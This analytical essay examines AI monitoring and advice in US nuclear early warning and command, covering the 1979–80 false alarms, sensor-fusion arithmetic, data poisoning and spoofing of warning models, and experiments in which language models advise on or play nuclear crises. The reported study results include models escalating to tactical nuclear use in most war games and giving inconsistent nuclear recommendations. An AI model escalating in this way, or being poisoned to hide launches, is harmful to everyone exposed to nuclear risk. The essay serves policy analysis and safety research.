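The American alarms support the premise that errors spread, but the warning reached the four command posts at nearly the same time. The satellites and one of the radar systems fed all four directly, and NORAD's computers automatically sent their results to the other three. A monitor would have had seconds to act before every post had the data, unless it withheld the data from all of them. The response moved more slowly, from duty officers to bomber crews to airborne command posts, and people could stop it along the way. In the State Department memorandum *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the NORAD computer to a burglar alarm with no direct role in decisions to retaliate.

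A false alarm can also spread to the other side. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw American forces going on alert might raise their own alert level. One official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

The argument for intervening early applies better to launch orders than to warnings, because a single emergency action message can go to many crews at once and one check before transmission covers them all. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* estimates that the United States keeps roughly 900 weapons ready for immediate launch, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative stresses that a president cannot countermand the order if the alarm later proves false.

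But a monitor's own mistake would spread in the same way. Three other command posts relied on NORAD's message equipment, and a fault in a cheap chip inside it sent false information to two of them. An automated monitor in that position could send a mistaken "no attack" to all of them at once. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that automation is often brittle outside the conditions its designers expected, and that it encourages automation bias in a crisis.

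Supporters of early monitoring can answer that the command posts should keep receiving sensor data directly. NORAD and SAC adopted that remedy in 1980. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer then had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. The three main centres also kept a secure telephone line open, which Brzezinski (1980) describes in a fact sheet for the defense secretary as a way to override false computer data. Officers can catch a monitor's mistakes only if they also receive the original, unfiltered data to compare with its output.

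### Who notices the fault?

A retired US Army officer argues in Small Wars Journal that officers close to the sensors recognise faults that a distant general staff would miss. The article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI in Petrov's place accepts the false report and passes it on. The Soviet General Staff, too far removed from the daily running of the warning system to see the error, responds with its whole arsenal.

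An incident in March 1980 supports him. An operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position during a test, and simulated data again went out as real. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) reports that staff had briefed everyone involved 72 hours earlier and had opened a voice line, so they recognised the error immediately. They could not have learned that a test was under way by analysing the signal, so a monitor would need the test schedule as well as the sensor data.

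Petrov's case supports early intervention less than his reputation suggests. One reason he gave for his decision was that nobody starts a war with five missiles, but a general staff should be able to judge that at least as well as a watch officer. His distance from the leadership may have helped by letting him treat the report as a technical question before it became a national emergency. But that is a guess about his state of mind, and he also cited his gut feeling and his fear of starting a war.

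The chip alarm contradicts the claim more directly. SAC's officers, further along the chain, telephoned NORAD to question the missiles on their screens. NORAD's staff knew the sensors showed no missiles but could not see the false numbers their own equipment was sending. Both groups were needed to find the contradiction. Direct access to the sensors mattered more than being close to them in the chain. SAC had that access, but its controller's instructions still required him to alert the bombers.

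Launch crews have no such access, so the premise about ignorance applies much more strongly to them. The main claimed exception is the missile crews on Okinawa who, according to a disputed account, questioned a launch order in 1962.

A monitor on the satellites and radars would also have missed the chip fault, which lay further along the chain. NORAD responded by installing a display of outgoing messages and software that traced each message through its preparation and confirmed that the output matched the input. This fits the case for early intervention if "early" means soon after each place where an error can start. That is a sensible reading, but it requires several monitors along the chain, each of which can make its own mistakes.

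### More data but less certainty

Early checkers have access to the raw measurements, the state of the instruments and the people who operate them, but not to evidence that arrives later. In the first minute of an attack there may be only a heat signature, and Hart and Goldwater noted that other events in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce a similar one. Engineers cannot simply make the satellites less sensitive, because the satellites might then miss a launch.

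Two cases show how misleading the first evidence can be. A missile warning woke Odom in October 1979, but the object was an old rocket body falling out of orbit. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) records that one of three West Coast radars had reported it as a submarine launch "with high confidence". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired real missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) describes one whose possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Officers ended the threat assessment conference after five minutes, once they had placed the impacts in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

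A monitor that had to choose between "attack" and "no attack" in the first minute could have failed in both cases. It could do better by passing on the warning with an accurate statement of its uncertainty, then revising it as radar data arrived. The five minutes spent on the Kamchatka missiles produced new and better evidence.

The officers of 1979 and 1980 were also fortunate that their sensors detected no missiles when the displays falsely showed an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a Soviet missile test at the same time, or a serious political crisis, could have made either alarm far more dangerous. The Kuril launches came only four months after the simulated attack. Had the two coincided, the sensors would have detected some real missiles, and officers would have had to explain why these did not match the hundreds on the screen.

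New sensors may complicate early judgements further. Hays suggests that indications from the current infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president, but asks how officers should weigh lower-quality data from larger groups of satellites that lack the same nuclear certification. More satellites would give an early monitor more data to compare, but also more weak signals to interpret.

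### What a wrongly suppressed warning costs

The president's limited decision time is a reason to check alarms early, because an alarm that duty officers dismiss in two minutes never uses any of that time. Horowitz and colleagues make the same point about automation in general, which can give leaders more time if the military uses it well. But a monitor that holds back a true warning leaves the president less time to decide. If it waits three minutes for radar confirmation of a submarine attack, the president has three minutes left instead of six. The same wait during an intercontinental attack would still leave eighteen.

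Hart and Goldwater saw a related danger in the chip alarm. The controllers handled the false data well, but "an air of confusion" followed once they had identified it. The senators asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. The same problem would arise with a monitor that had just dismissed several false alarms from a faulty component, and staff might be more willing to believe its next dismissal.

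The harm from delay depends partly on policy. In June 1980 Odom, in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, urged investment in forces and communications that could survive an attack and respond "at a time of our choosing", rather than in the five or ten minutes that NORAD could provide. If the president did not have to launch before the missiles landed, a late warning would rule out fewer options. It could still leave too little time for the president to reach safety and for the bombers to take off. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that waiting lowers the risk of retaliating against a false alarm, but that any nuclear detonation on US territory would be catastrophic.

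In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress asked for a study of ways to give the president more time to decide. The result was Chambers, Warden and colleagues' *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*. Until the president has that time, early intervention is much easier to justify when a monitor marks a warning as doubtful than when it withholds the warning. Bomber crews can start their engines on a doubtful warning and shut them down again, as they did twice in June 1980, but they cannot recover the minutes lost if the warning never reaches them.

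## Monitors in the early-warning system

A monitor that marks warnings as doubtful would have to work where the measurements arrive, at the sensor sites and in NORAD's warning centre. Hays notes that US warning satellites have used software to tell missile plumes from background heat since the 1970s. According to Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), today's warning systems still identify launches with fixed rules. Machine learning would let these systems also use patterns that software finds in past data, including patterns that nobody could have written as a rule.

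### What the software would do

The simplest job for a monitor is to score how closely a new signal resembles known launches. Engineers would train a model on recordings of past launches, from tests and wars, and of things that resemble them, such as reflected sunlight. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest comparing the signal's infrared signature with those of earlier launches from the same place. That would help with a known missile field, but less with a submarine, which can fire from a stretch of ocean with no launch history.

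Fusing data from many sensors is harder. The software has to align the readings in time and position, work out which ones belong to the same object, and estimate what the object is and where it is going. Hypersonic missiles make the last step difficult because they manoeuvre in flight. A model could compare the flight so far with known missile types and likely targets. Its prediction would improve as the missile flew on, but leaders would have less time to use it.

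Software could also look for sensor faults by comparing each instrument's readings with its normal behaviour. Agahi considers this especially useful because technical failures caused several past false alarms. Fault detection needs only a long record of the equipment working normally, not examples of nuclear attacks.

### Northrop Grumman and the false tracks

The best-documented project tackles false missile tracks. A track is the path that software builds by joining successive detections of what seems to be one moving object. Staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from the Space Force command that buys its satellites. That works out to five or six real events a month. A real event is any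 actual missile flight, such as a test or a launch in a distant war, and need not be an attack on the United States.

The defence company Northrop Grumman developed software to sort these tracks by features such as speed, shape and altitude. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80 per cent of the false tracks and kept every real one. At the rates Sodders gives, operators would then face 240 false alarms for each real event instead of 1,200. They would have much less work, but each remaining track would still have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of being a missile.

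The perfect score on real missiles is harder to interpret, because Sodders does not say how many of the tracks were real. If the mix matched daily operations, only about 83 were. A filter that wrongly discards 3 per cent of real missiles would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of making no errors on that many tracks. To be 95 per cent confident that the filter discards fewer than one real missile in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 real tracks and no mistakes. Collecting that many new tracks at five or six a month would take more than forty years, so testers would have to rely on archives.

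If the filter occasionally rejected a real missile at random, a large attack would still be visible, since losing one missile in a hundred leaves ninety-nine on the screen. Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a filter that rejected a new type of missile for flying unlike the old ones could reject every missile of that type at once.

What happens to a rejected track also matters. Sodders describes software that reduces the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told the defence news site C4ISRNET in January 2024 that the system would mark a track as doubtful but still show it to the operator, who would decide. Stengel's version can only inform or warn, but one that removed tracks from the screen would block warnings at the lowest level of the hierarchy.

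In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim reported that Northrop's software would start operational use in 2025, in the ground stations of the main infrared warning satellites. The 80 per cent figure predates operational use, and Agahi cited no results from live use when discussing the software in November 2026.

### Putting everything in one picture

NORAD already has a data-fusion system called Pathfinder. Mishra and Reiner write that it combines data previously kept in separate systems, from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, so operators can assess threats faster.

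In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a more ambitious system. The *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds with classified intelligence reports. It must display new data within five seconds of arrival, and preferably within two. It must also give a confidence score for its outputs, show its reasoning and record where the data came from.

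DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop or "automated workflows", with direct links to drive automated command and control. The notice concerns "space and missile threats" and does not mention nuclear command. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) connects it with missile defence, where commanders have to allocate scarce interceptors quickly and a false alarm may waste one. An error rate that is tolerable there could be unacceptable in a system that can wake the president, so good results in missile defence would not justify using the software in such a system.

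The pressure for speed in missile defence also applies to missile detection. Hruby and Miller report that in 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then NORAD's commander, advocated a human on the loop rather than in the loop for detecting nuclear missiles, so that the United States could benefit from the speed of machines.

DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) describes contracts for Project Hydra, a Space Force project that will link existing ground systems so that one site can immediately use another's data. Hydra is for tactical command rather than nuclear warning, but it reflects the same preference for a single shared picture.

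### How much one alarm proves

Even a very good sensor gives mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack is under way in one of every 10,000 cases a sensor checks. The sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other cases. About 99 per cent of its alarms would then be false.

If a sensor correctly classifies 99 per cent of both attacks and non-attacks, and 100 cases in a million are attacks, it raises an alarm in 99 of the attacks and in 9,999 of the 999,900 non-attacks. Given an alarm, the chance of an attack is 99 out of 10,098, or about 1 per cent. People who hear that a sensor is "99 per cent accurate" tend to expect a figure near 99 per cent.

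If a second sensor of the same quality is added, and its errors are independent of the first one's, both sensors raise an alarm in 98 of the 100 attacks. Both give false alarms in 100 cases, which is 1 per cent of the 9,999 in which the first sensor did. The chance of an attack given two alarms is therefore 98 out of 198, or about 50 per cent. With a third such sensor, the chance given three alarms would be 99 per cent.

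This arithmetic is the basis for dual phenomenology, the rule that two different kinds of sensor must both detect an attack before it is confirmed. Their errors are roughly independent because they rely on different physics. Sunlight glinting off a cloud can look like a rocket engine to an infrared satellite, but it returns no radar echo. Orbital debris can return an echo, but it has no burning engine for the satellite to detect. Even when the rule works as intended, it would fail to confirm two real attacks out of a hundred, because at least one of these sensors would miss them.

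The estimated chance of an attack before any alarm matters as much as the sensors do. If a severe crisis raised that chance to one in a hundred, one alarm would put the probability of an attack at 50 per cent, and two would put it at 99 per cent. Any program that reports this probability must therefore include an assumption about the starting chance. Someone has to set that number, and an officer who reads the result needs to know what it was.

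The second sensor may also be missing. Hays points out that the United States became more exposed to missiles from the south when it closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, and that China tested a weapon in 2021 that could exploit the gap. Ground radars also detect hypersonic missiles late. Hruby and Miller suggest that two different types of space sensor might then confirm each other, which could work only to the extent that the two types fail for different reasons.

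### When two sensors share one model

A fusion model can destroy the independence that makes the second sensor valuable. Suppose the satellite and the radar both send their data to one model, and a fault in that model sometimes produces a false detection in both streams at once. Each sensor still has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The only change is the share of those false alarms that come from the common fault:

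| Share of false alarms from the common fault | False double alarms per million cases | Chance of attack, given both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 198 | 33% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,081 | 8% |
| Half | 5,025 | 2% |
| All | 9,999 | 1% |

The second sensor loses most of its benefit if one false alarm in ten has a common cause, and all of it if every false alarm does. A tester who examined each data stream separately would find the same 1 per cent error rate in every row. A program that assumes the sensors are independent would report a 50 per cent chance of attack in every row.

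A shared fault can also hide an attack. Two independent sensors that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss one attack in 10,000. But if the same model interprets both data streams and misreads a new type of missile, it could miss that missile in both streams every time.

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, makes a similar point about the NORAD false alarm of November 1979. Lin argues that an AI that integrated all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one, because a realistic exercise supplies all the sensor data that an attack would. Someone had to look outside those data to see that the warning was false.

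As Lin says, a model that got its data from NORAD's contaminated computers would have reported an attack. But a model connected directly to the satellites and radars could have found that their data didn't match NORAD's, as officers with direct connections did.

### An algorithm that argues the alarm is false

Most of these projects aim to detect threats faster or with more confidence. Sankaran proposed a different aim in 2019. He doubted that AI could do more than slightly improve the speed and quality of an already advanced warning system. He thought the neglected problem was the position of the people who receive the warning. He quoted the physicist Richard Garwin, who wrote that the system reduces the decision-maker's role "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors". Sankaran wanted an algorithm that could counter overwhelming fear with reasons to believe that no attack was happening.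 It would learn from past false alerts and check an alarm against both technical data and other kinds of evidence.

The value of such a program depends on whether it can also find nothing wrong with an alarm. In the illustrative case, two independent sensors have raised an alarm and the chance of attack is 50 per cent. Suppose the program objects to 90 per cent of false alarms and, by mistake, to 1 per cent of real attacks. The chance of attack then falls to about 1 per cent if the program objects and rises to about 91 per cent if it does not. Sankaran hoped the algorithm would also reassure leaders that they were acting on a valid warning, which it could do by not objecting.

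A program that can only raise confidence in an attack is logically flawed. If a matching signature is evidence of an attack, then searching for one and not finding it must be evidence against an attack, so a program that reports only its matches will overstate the danger on average. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and build an algorithm that produces an argument for a false alarm every time. Such an argument gives officers no information, however persuasive it is, because they would hear it in a real attack too. The designers would have to measure how often the algorithm produces such arguments during real attacks, and there are no past attacks to test it on.

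Of Sankaran's two historical examples, Petrov's rejection of a false missile report supports his argument better. The other example is Leonard Perroots, an American general who recommended against raising US readiness in 1983, when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. The Soviet alert was real, and a presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed" because he did not know how worried Moscow was. An algorithm that tested whether the signs of alert were genuine would have found that they were. To reach Perroots's recommendation, it would have needed to work out why the Soviet Union was on alert, which is much harder than spotting a faulty sensor.

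The proposal is strongest when there is concrete evidence that a warning is false, such as an exercise scheduled for that hour or a radar that should detect the supposed missiles but shows no echo. It is weaker when it relies on what a rational enemy would do, because an enemy who learned that the algorithm discounts small attacks would have a reason to begin with one.

### Learning about attacks without any

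There are many recordings of missile launches but none of a nuclear missile attack, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another. A model can therefore learn fairly well whether an object is a missile, but hardly at all whether the missile is part of a nuclear attack. A perfect missile detector would have confirmed every Soviet training launch of March 1980, because the missiles were real. Agahi similarly argues that software may detect a launch well but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to judge whether the launch is a genuine threat.

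Sankaran's algorithm has the same problem with false alarms. The satellites produce thousands of minor ones a month, but only a few serious ones have reached senior officers, and those had different causes. A model trained on so few cases might learn their incidental details, such as the small number of missiles in Petrov's alarm.

New missiles make the old data less useful. Stengel told C4ISRNET that as countries change their weapons, engineers have to add the new ones to the training scenarios. They can do this only after someone has observed the weapon, and that might not happen until it is used. He said more sensitive sensors add to the difficulty because they produce more false tracks.

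The usual proposal is to simulate the missing data. Engineers can model how a new rocket burns, or how a hypersonic missile might turn, and train a detection model on the results. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) favours bidders that can generate or use synthetic data. Hruby and Miller accept that simulation is necessary but say it cannot replace large amounts of real data. A simulated attack reflects its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would attack, and a model trained on it will learn those beliefs.

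An early-warning model trained on simulated attacks might also assign a higher probability of attack to exercise data that leaked into the live system, as happened in 1979, than to a real attack that differed from the simulations. Engineers could reduce this risk by marking every simulated message so that the live system rejects it.

### Deliberate deception

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, but an enemy can also cause them on purpose. Hruby and Miller describe two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker slips misleading examples into the training data, and the resulting error may go unnoticed until the model is in use. In spoofing, the attacker alters the input to a trained model, sometimes so slightly that a person would not notice. An enemy might use either method to hide a launch. Hruby and Miller also warn that a third party could send fake signs of an attack as a diversion.

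Faults in a satellite and a radar rarely coincide by accident, but an attacker can cause both at once. To deceive both sensors physically, the attacker would have to fake a heat source for the satellite and an echo for the radar, at matching times and places. If the sensors feed a shared fusion model, compromising that model alone may have the same effect. In Hays's fictional first-strike scenario, attempts to poison AI training data begin months before the crisis.

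The software needs regular retraining to keep up with new missiles, and DIU lists automated retraining among the features that would distinguish a bid. But each round of retraining is another opportunity to insert bad data, and it changes the model that testers approved. For a nuclear warning system, a slower cycle in which people inspect the new data and repeat the tests looks safer, although the model would sometimes be out of date.

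### Confidence scores and commercial sensors

A confidence score is useful only if it matches the error rate. Of the alerts that a model scores at 90 per cent, nine in ten should be real. Even a well-built model can fail this test if attacks are rarer in service than in its training data. Suppose engineers train the illustrative sensor's software on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, a common way to compensate for rare events. In that training set an alarm is right 99 per cent of the time, so the software reports 99 per cent confidence. In service, where one case in 10,000 is an attack, the correct figure is 1 per cent. Engineers can correct for this if they know the true base rate, but nobody knows it for nuclear attacks.

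DIU requires confidence scores but sets no standard for how closely they must match reality. It favors bids that prove performance on representative operational cases but does not require that proof. Testers could check scores for "this is a missile" against the handful of real launches each month. They have no comparable way to check scores for "this is an attack", which is a reason not to display those scores as precise percentages.

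Commercial sensors add data of uneven quality. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* reports that the Defense Innovation Unit plans to demonstrate low-cost sensors in orbit within two years, to track missiles and tell decoys from real threats. Hays's question of how much weight to give uncertified data applies to sensors like these.

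Suppose a cheaper sensor detects 90 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms in 10 per cent of cases where there is no attack. If it independently confirms an alarm from the better sensor, the chance of attack rises from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. An officer who gave its alarm the same weight as the better sensor's would put the chance at 50 per cent. Several cheap sensors could together provide strong evidence, but satellites from one manufacturer may share parts and software, so they could all make the same mistake.

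### Separate models and raw evidence

The most direct remedy for shared faults is to give each kind of sensor its own model. One model would analyze the infrared data and another the radar data. They would be trained on different data, preferably by different developers, and officers would see both results side by side. This fits Hays's requirement that fusion software preserve corroborated indications from independent sensors. It also fits one of Lin's tests for a lower-risk use of AI, that people can carry on competently if the AI fails.

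Separate monitors may miss attacks, most likely by hypersonic missiles, that leave only faint traces in each data stream and become clear when software combines them. NORAD could also run a model that combines the streams, as long as nobody counts its output as further confirmation, since it draws on the same data. Separate models can also share hidden weaknesses, for instance if both developers train their models on the same simulated missile.

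A requirement to show the raw evidence would protect against errors that the models share. Lin describes a fully automated chain that ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. A human would technically be in the loop but would have only the information the AI supplied. DIU's demand for reasoning and data sources helps prevent this, but a record of sources is useful only if someone has time to read them.

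In routine conditions, operators have time to examine events themselves, since the 6,500 a month amount to about nine an hour across the whole system and most are trivial. But Anita McCorvey, who proposed the false-track project, wants to minimise what operators have to read and evaluate, so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". Operators who rarely look at raw tracks may be slow to interpret one when it matters. Hruby and Miller doubt that a person could notice an AI's error, or reach an independent result, in the minutes available.

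In a mass attack, hundreds of objects would appear within minutes and officers could examine only a few, so designers would have to decide beforehand what the display shows first. It should start with any disagreement between the satellites and the radars. Beside that, it should show when each sensor last passed a check, so that an officer can tell a sensor that detects no missiles from one that has stopped working.

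## AI advice to the leader and senior commanders

On the emergency conference that follows NORAD's assessment, AI could help the president and senior advisers with four jobs, and each is harder to check than the one before it:

| Job | What people can check it against | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the warning | NORAD's assessment and the sensor data | The summary omits a doubt |
| Estimate its uncertainty | Past alarms, only a few of them serious | A precise figure hides a guess |
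| Predict an adversary's response | Past crises, none of which became a nuclear war | The forecast inherits a wrong assumption |
| Draft or compare options | Target data and weapon effects, but no correct answer on whether to strike | A good option drops off the list |

Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, considers AI less risky where people have time to review its output and a clear ground truth to test it against. Planning a cruise missile's route months in advance meets both conditions, while recommending a strike during a crisis meets neither.

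RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes a possible adviser made up of several specialised models. One would map the possible steps of escalation, another would estimate military effectiveness, and others would model the adversary's perceptions or look for ways to end the war. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that AI could also track which targets had been destroyed during a nuclear war, so that a president did not order more strikes than necessary.

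Much of the AI-assisted work would happen before the president joined the call. Military planners prepare the options in advance, and senior commanders recommend among them. If a planner's software ranks a limited option last and the planner drops it, the president may never know about it.

### The case for helping here

The president and senior advisers have political knowledge that a warning centre lacks, such as what a foreign minister said that morning, and they have the authority to act on it. A monitor at this level could also catch a leader's bad decision earlier than a monitor anywhere else in the hierarchy.

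Supporters also expect AI to save time. At the *PONI Live Debate* (2025), held by the Washington think tank CSIS, the defence consultant Sarah Mineiro argued that machines should process the data so that people have longer to think about the consequences. If reaching and briefing the president takes four of the six minutes that a submarine attack might leave, shortening the briefing by one minute would give the president three minutes to decide instead of two.

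In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, calls for models of Chinese decision-making built from leaders' profiles, assumed objectives and the current position of forces. In his example, the United States considers destroying a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 per cent chance that China attacks American bases in Guam and Japan with conventional weapons, 20 per cent that it does nothing, 10 per cent that it destroys the Guam base with a nuclear weapon, and 2 per cent that it strikes Hawaii with one. Commanders would treat the result as "a single input".

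Many presidents would find a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear reply too high, so those numbers would be very useful if they were right, but nobody could check them. Fifty similar crises would produce one strike on Hawaii on average if the true risk were 2 per cent, and five if it were 10 per cent, but there have not been fifty such crises. The forecast would also depend on the designers' assumptions about Chinese objectives, which a president reading "2 per cent" would not see unless someone put them on the same page.

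### Nobody can overrule the president

The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need the agreement of the defense secretary, the generals or Congress. Officers have a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, but they cannot veto a lawful one that they think would be disastrous.

US law gives no official a veto over a president's launch order, so a monitor that could block the president would have more power than the defense secretary. The monitor would be easy to evade if the president could order staff to switch it off or to take the launch order by telephone. If nobody could switch it off, its programmers would in effect hold a veto, and a software fault could stop the country from responding to a real attack.

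A delay is more plausible. A president could agree in advance that, when no missiles are in flight, any nuclear order will wait an hour while advisers go through the objections. The president could also waive the delay, so it would do more to prevent a hasty order than to stop a determined president. Congress could try to require the delay by law, but a president might argue that the law interfered with the powers of the commander in chief.

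AI advice could help a badly informed president a good deal, but it could do very little to restrain a reckless one. If the advice goes only to the president, a president set on a strike can ignore it or reword the question until the answer is more welcome. It would therefore also have to reach the other people on the conference. They could use a forecast to argue for waiting, and their lawyers could use it to test whether a proposed strike was lawful, but they could not refuse a lawful order because a model predicted a catastrophe. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they are very unlikely to manage it in the time a nuclear order takes.

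### Asking the same question five times

The objection to an AI adviser is that the way it frames the choice could steer the leader's decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a language model's advice changes when a question is reworded or simply repeated. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five courses to a named country: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

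No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its escalation answers. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

The models often gave different answers when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president or an aide who wants support for a nuclear threat may therefore only have to ask again to get it. If a model recommends the threat one time in five, someone who asks five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting that recommendation at least once.

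Staff could reduce this problem by running each question many times and showing the whole spread of answers. But consistent answers are not necessarily good. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving five matching answers on 72 per cent of prompts, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

To test the effect of framing, Jensen and colleagues added text saying that the situation threatened the state's survival and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. The choice of country mattered more, with models recommending a nuclear option in an average of 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Some of that gap may be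 reasonable, since countries have different doctrines. Language can matter too. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

These effects are modest for most models, but someone has to choose the wording of every real briefing. An aide who writes that the nation's survival is at stake may believe it, and may not know that the phrase changes the model's advice.

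No human experts answered the benchmark's questions, which is an important gap because experts might disagree with one another just as much or change their own answers within days. The format also left out much of what a good adviser would suggest, such as consulting allies, sending a private message or asking for more information. On a sample of prompts that also offered "None of the above", models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

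### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models act as leaders rather than advisers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

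In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare:

| Model | Used tactical weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. The game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents and miscommunication. In two games, this changed a lesser choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out war.

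GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The result is still worrying for anyone thinking of putting a model on the emergency conference, because a tester who tried GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have called it cautious.

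The models' forecasts are as relevant as their choices, because Peters wants AI to predict how an adversary will respond. The forecasts were often accurate until a deadline approached. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and forecast no more than a nuclear demonstration from GPT-5.2, which instead threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, Gemini raised the possibility that its opponent's empty threats were hiding preparations for a real attack, but forecast only another threat. An adviser with this weakness would mislead a president most when an adversary was about to change its behaviour, which is when the president would most need the forecast.

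### What a game can show about an adviser

News reports presented the 95 per cent figure as evidence that AI is inclined to start a nuclear war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that such fears distract from more realistic threats, but it also repeats that the models turned to nuclear weapons "95% of the time". The figure is the share of games that included nuclear use, not the share of decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns and gave the two sides 31 chances between them to use a nuclear weapon. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 47 per cent of such games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain much of the difference between the two experiments, but not all of it.

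The game's rules probably explain much of the rest. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright, so making concessions meant losing. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. Payne found it "somewhat alarming" that no model picked any of the eight options for concession or surrender, but a human player who wanted to win might have avoided them too. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that some war games require nuclear use because their designers want to study how to stop a war after it.

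If a deadline or an added sentence changes a model's advice in a simulated crisis, officials cannot safely assume that its advice would be consistent in a real one. But simulations cannot show how often this weakness would appear in a real crisis or whether a leader would follow the advice. Neither experiment included a human who received the advice and could argue with it. Developers have also replaced the models that Payne tested. Newer models may do better or worse, so a government would have to repeat the tests for each version it wanted to use.

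Older studies support the same conclusion. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models escalated in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Unlike the newer studies, the second study compared models with humans, but the models it tested are now very old.

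### Too much trust and too little

The harm from bad advice depends on whether people accept it. At the CSIS debate, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security cited the highly automated Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Its operators were nominally in control, but they did not understand how the system would behave in an unfamiliar situation, and they let it fire.

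People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, discusses both mistakes on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026). In an experiment published in 2024, he and Lauren Kahn tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft and could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least knowledge of AI tended slightly towards distrust, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much. This excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

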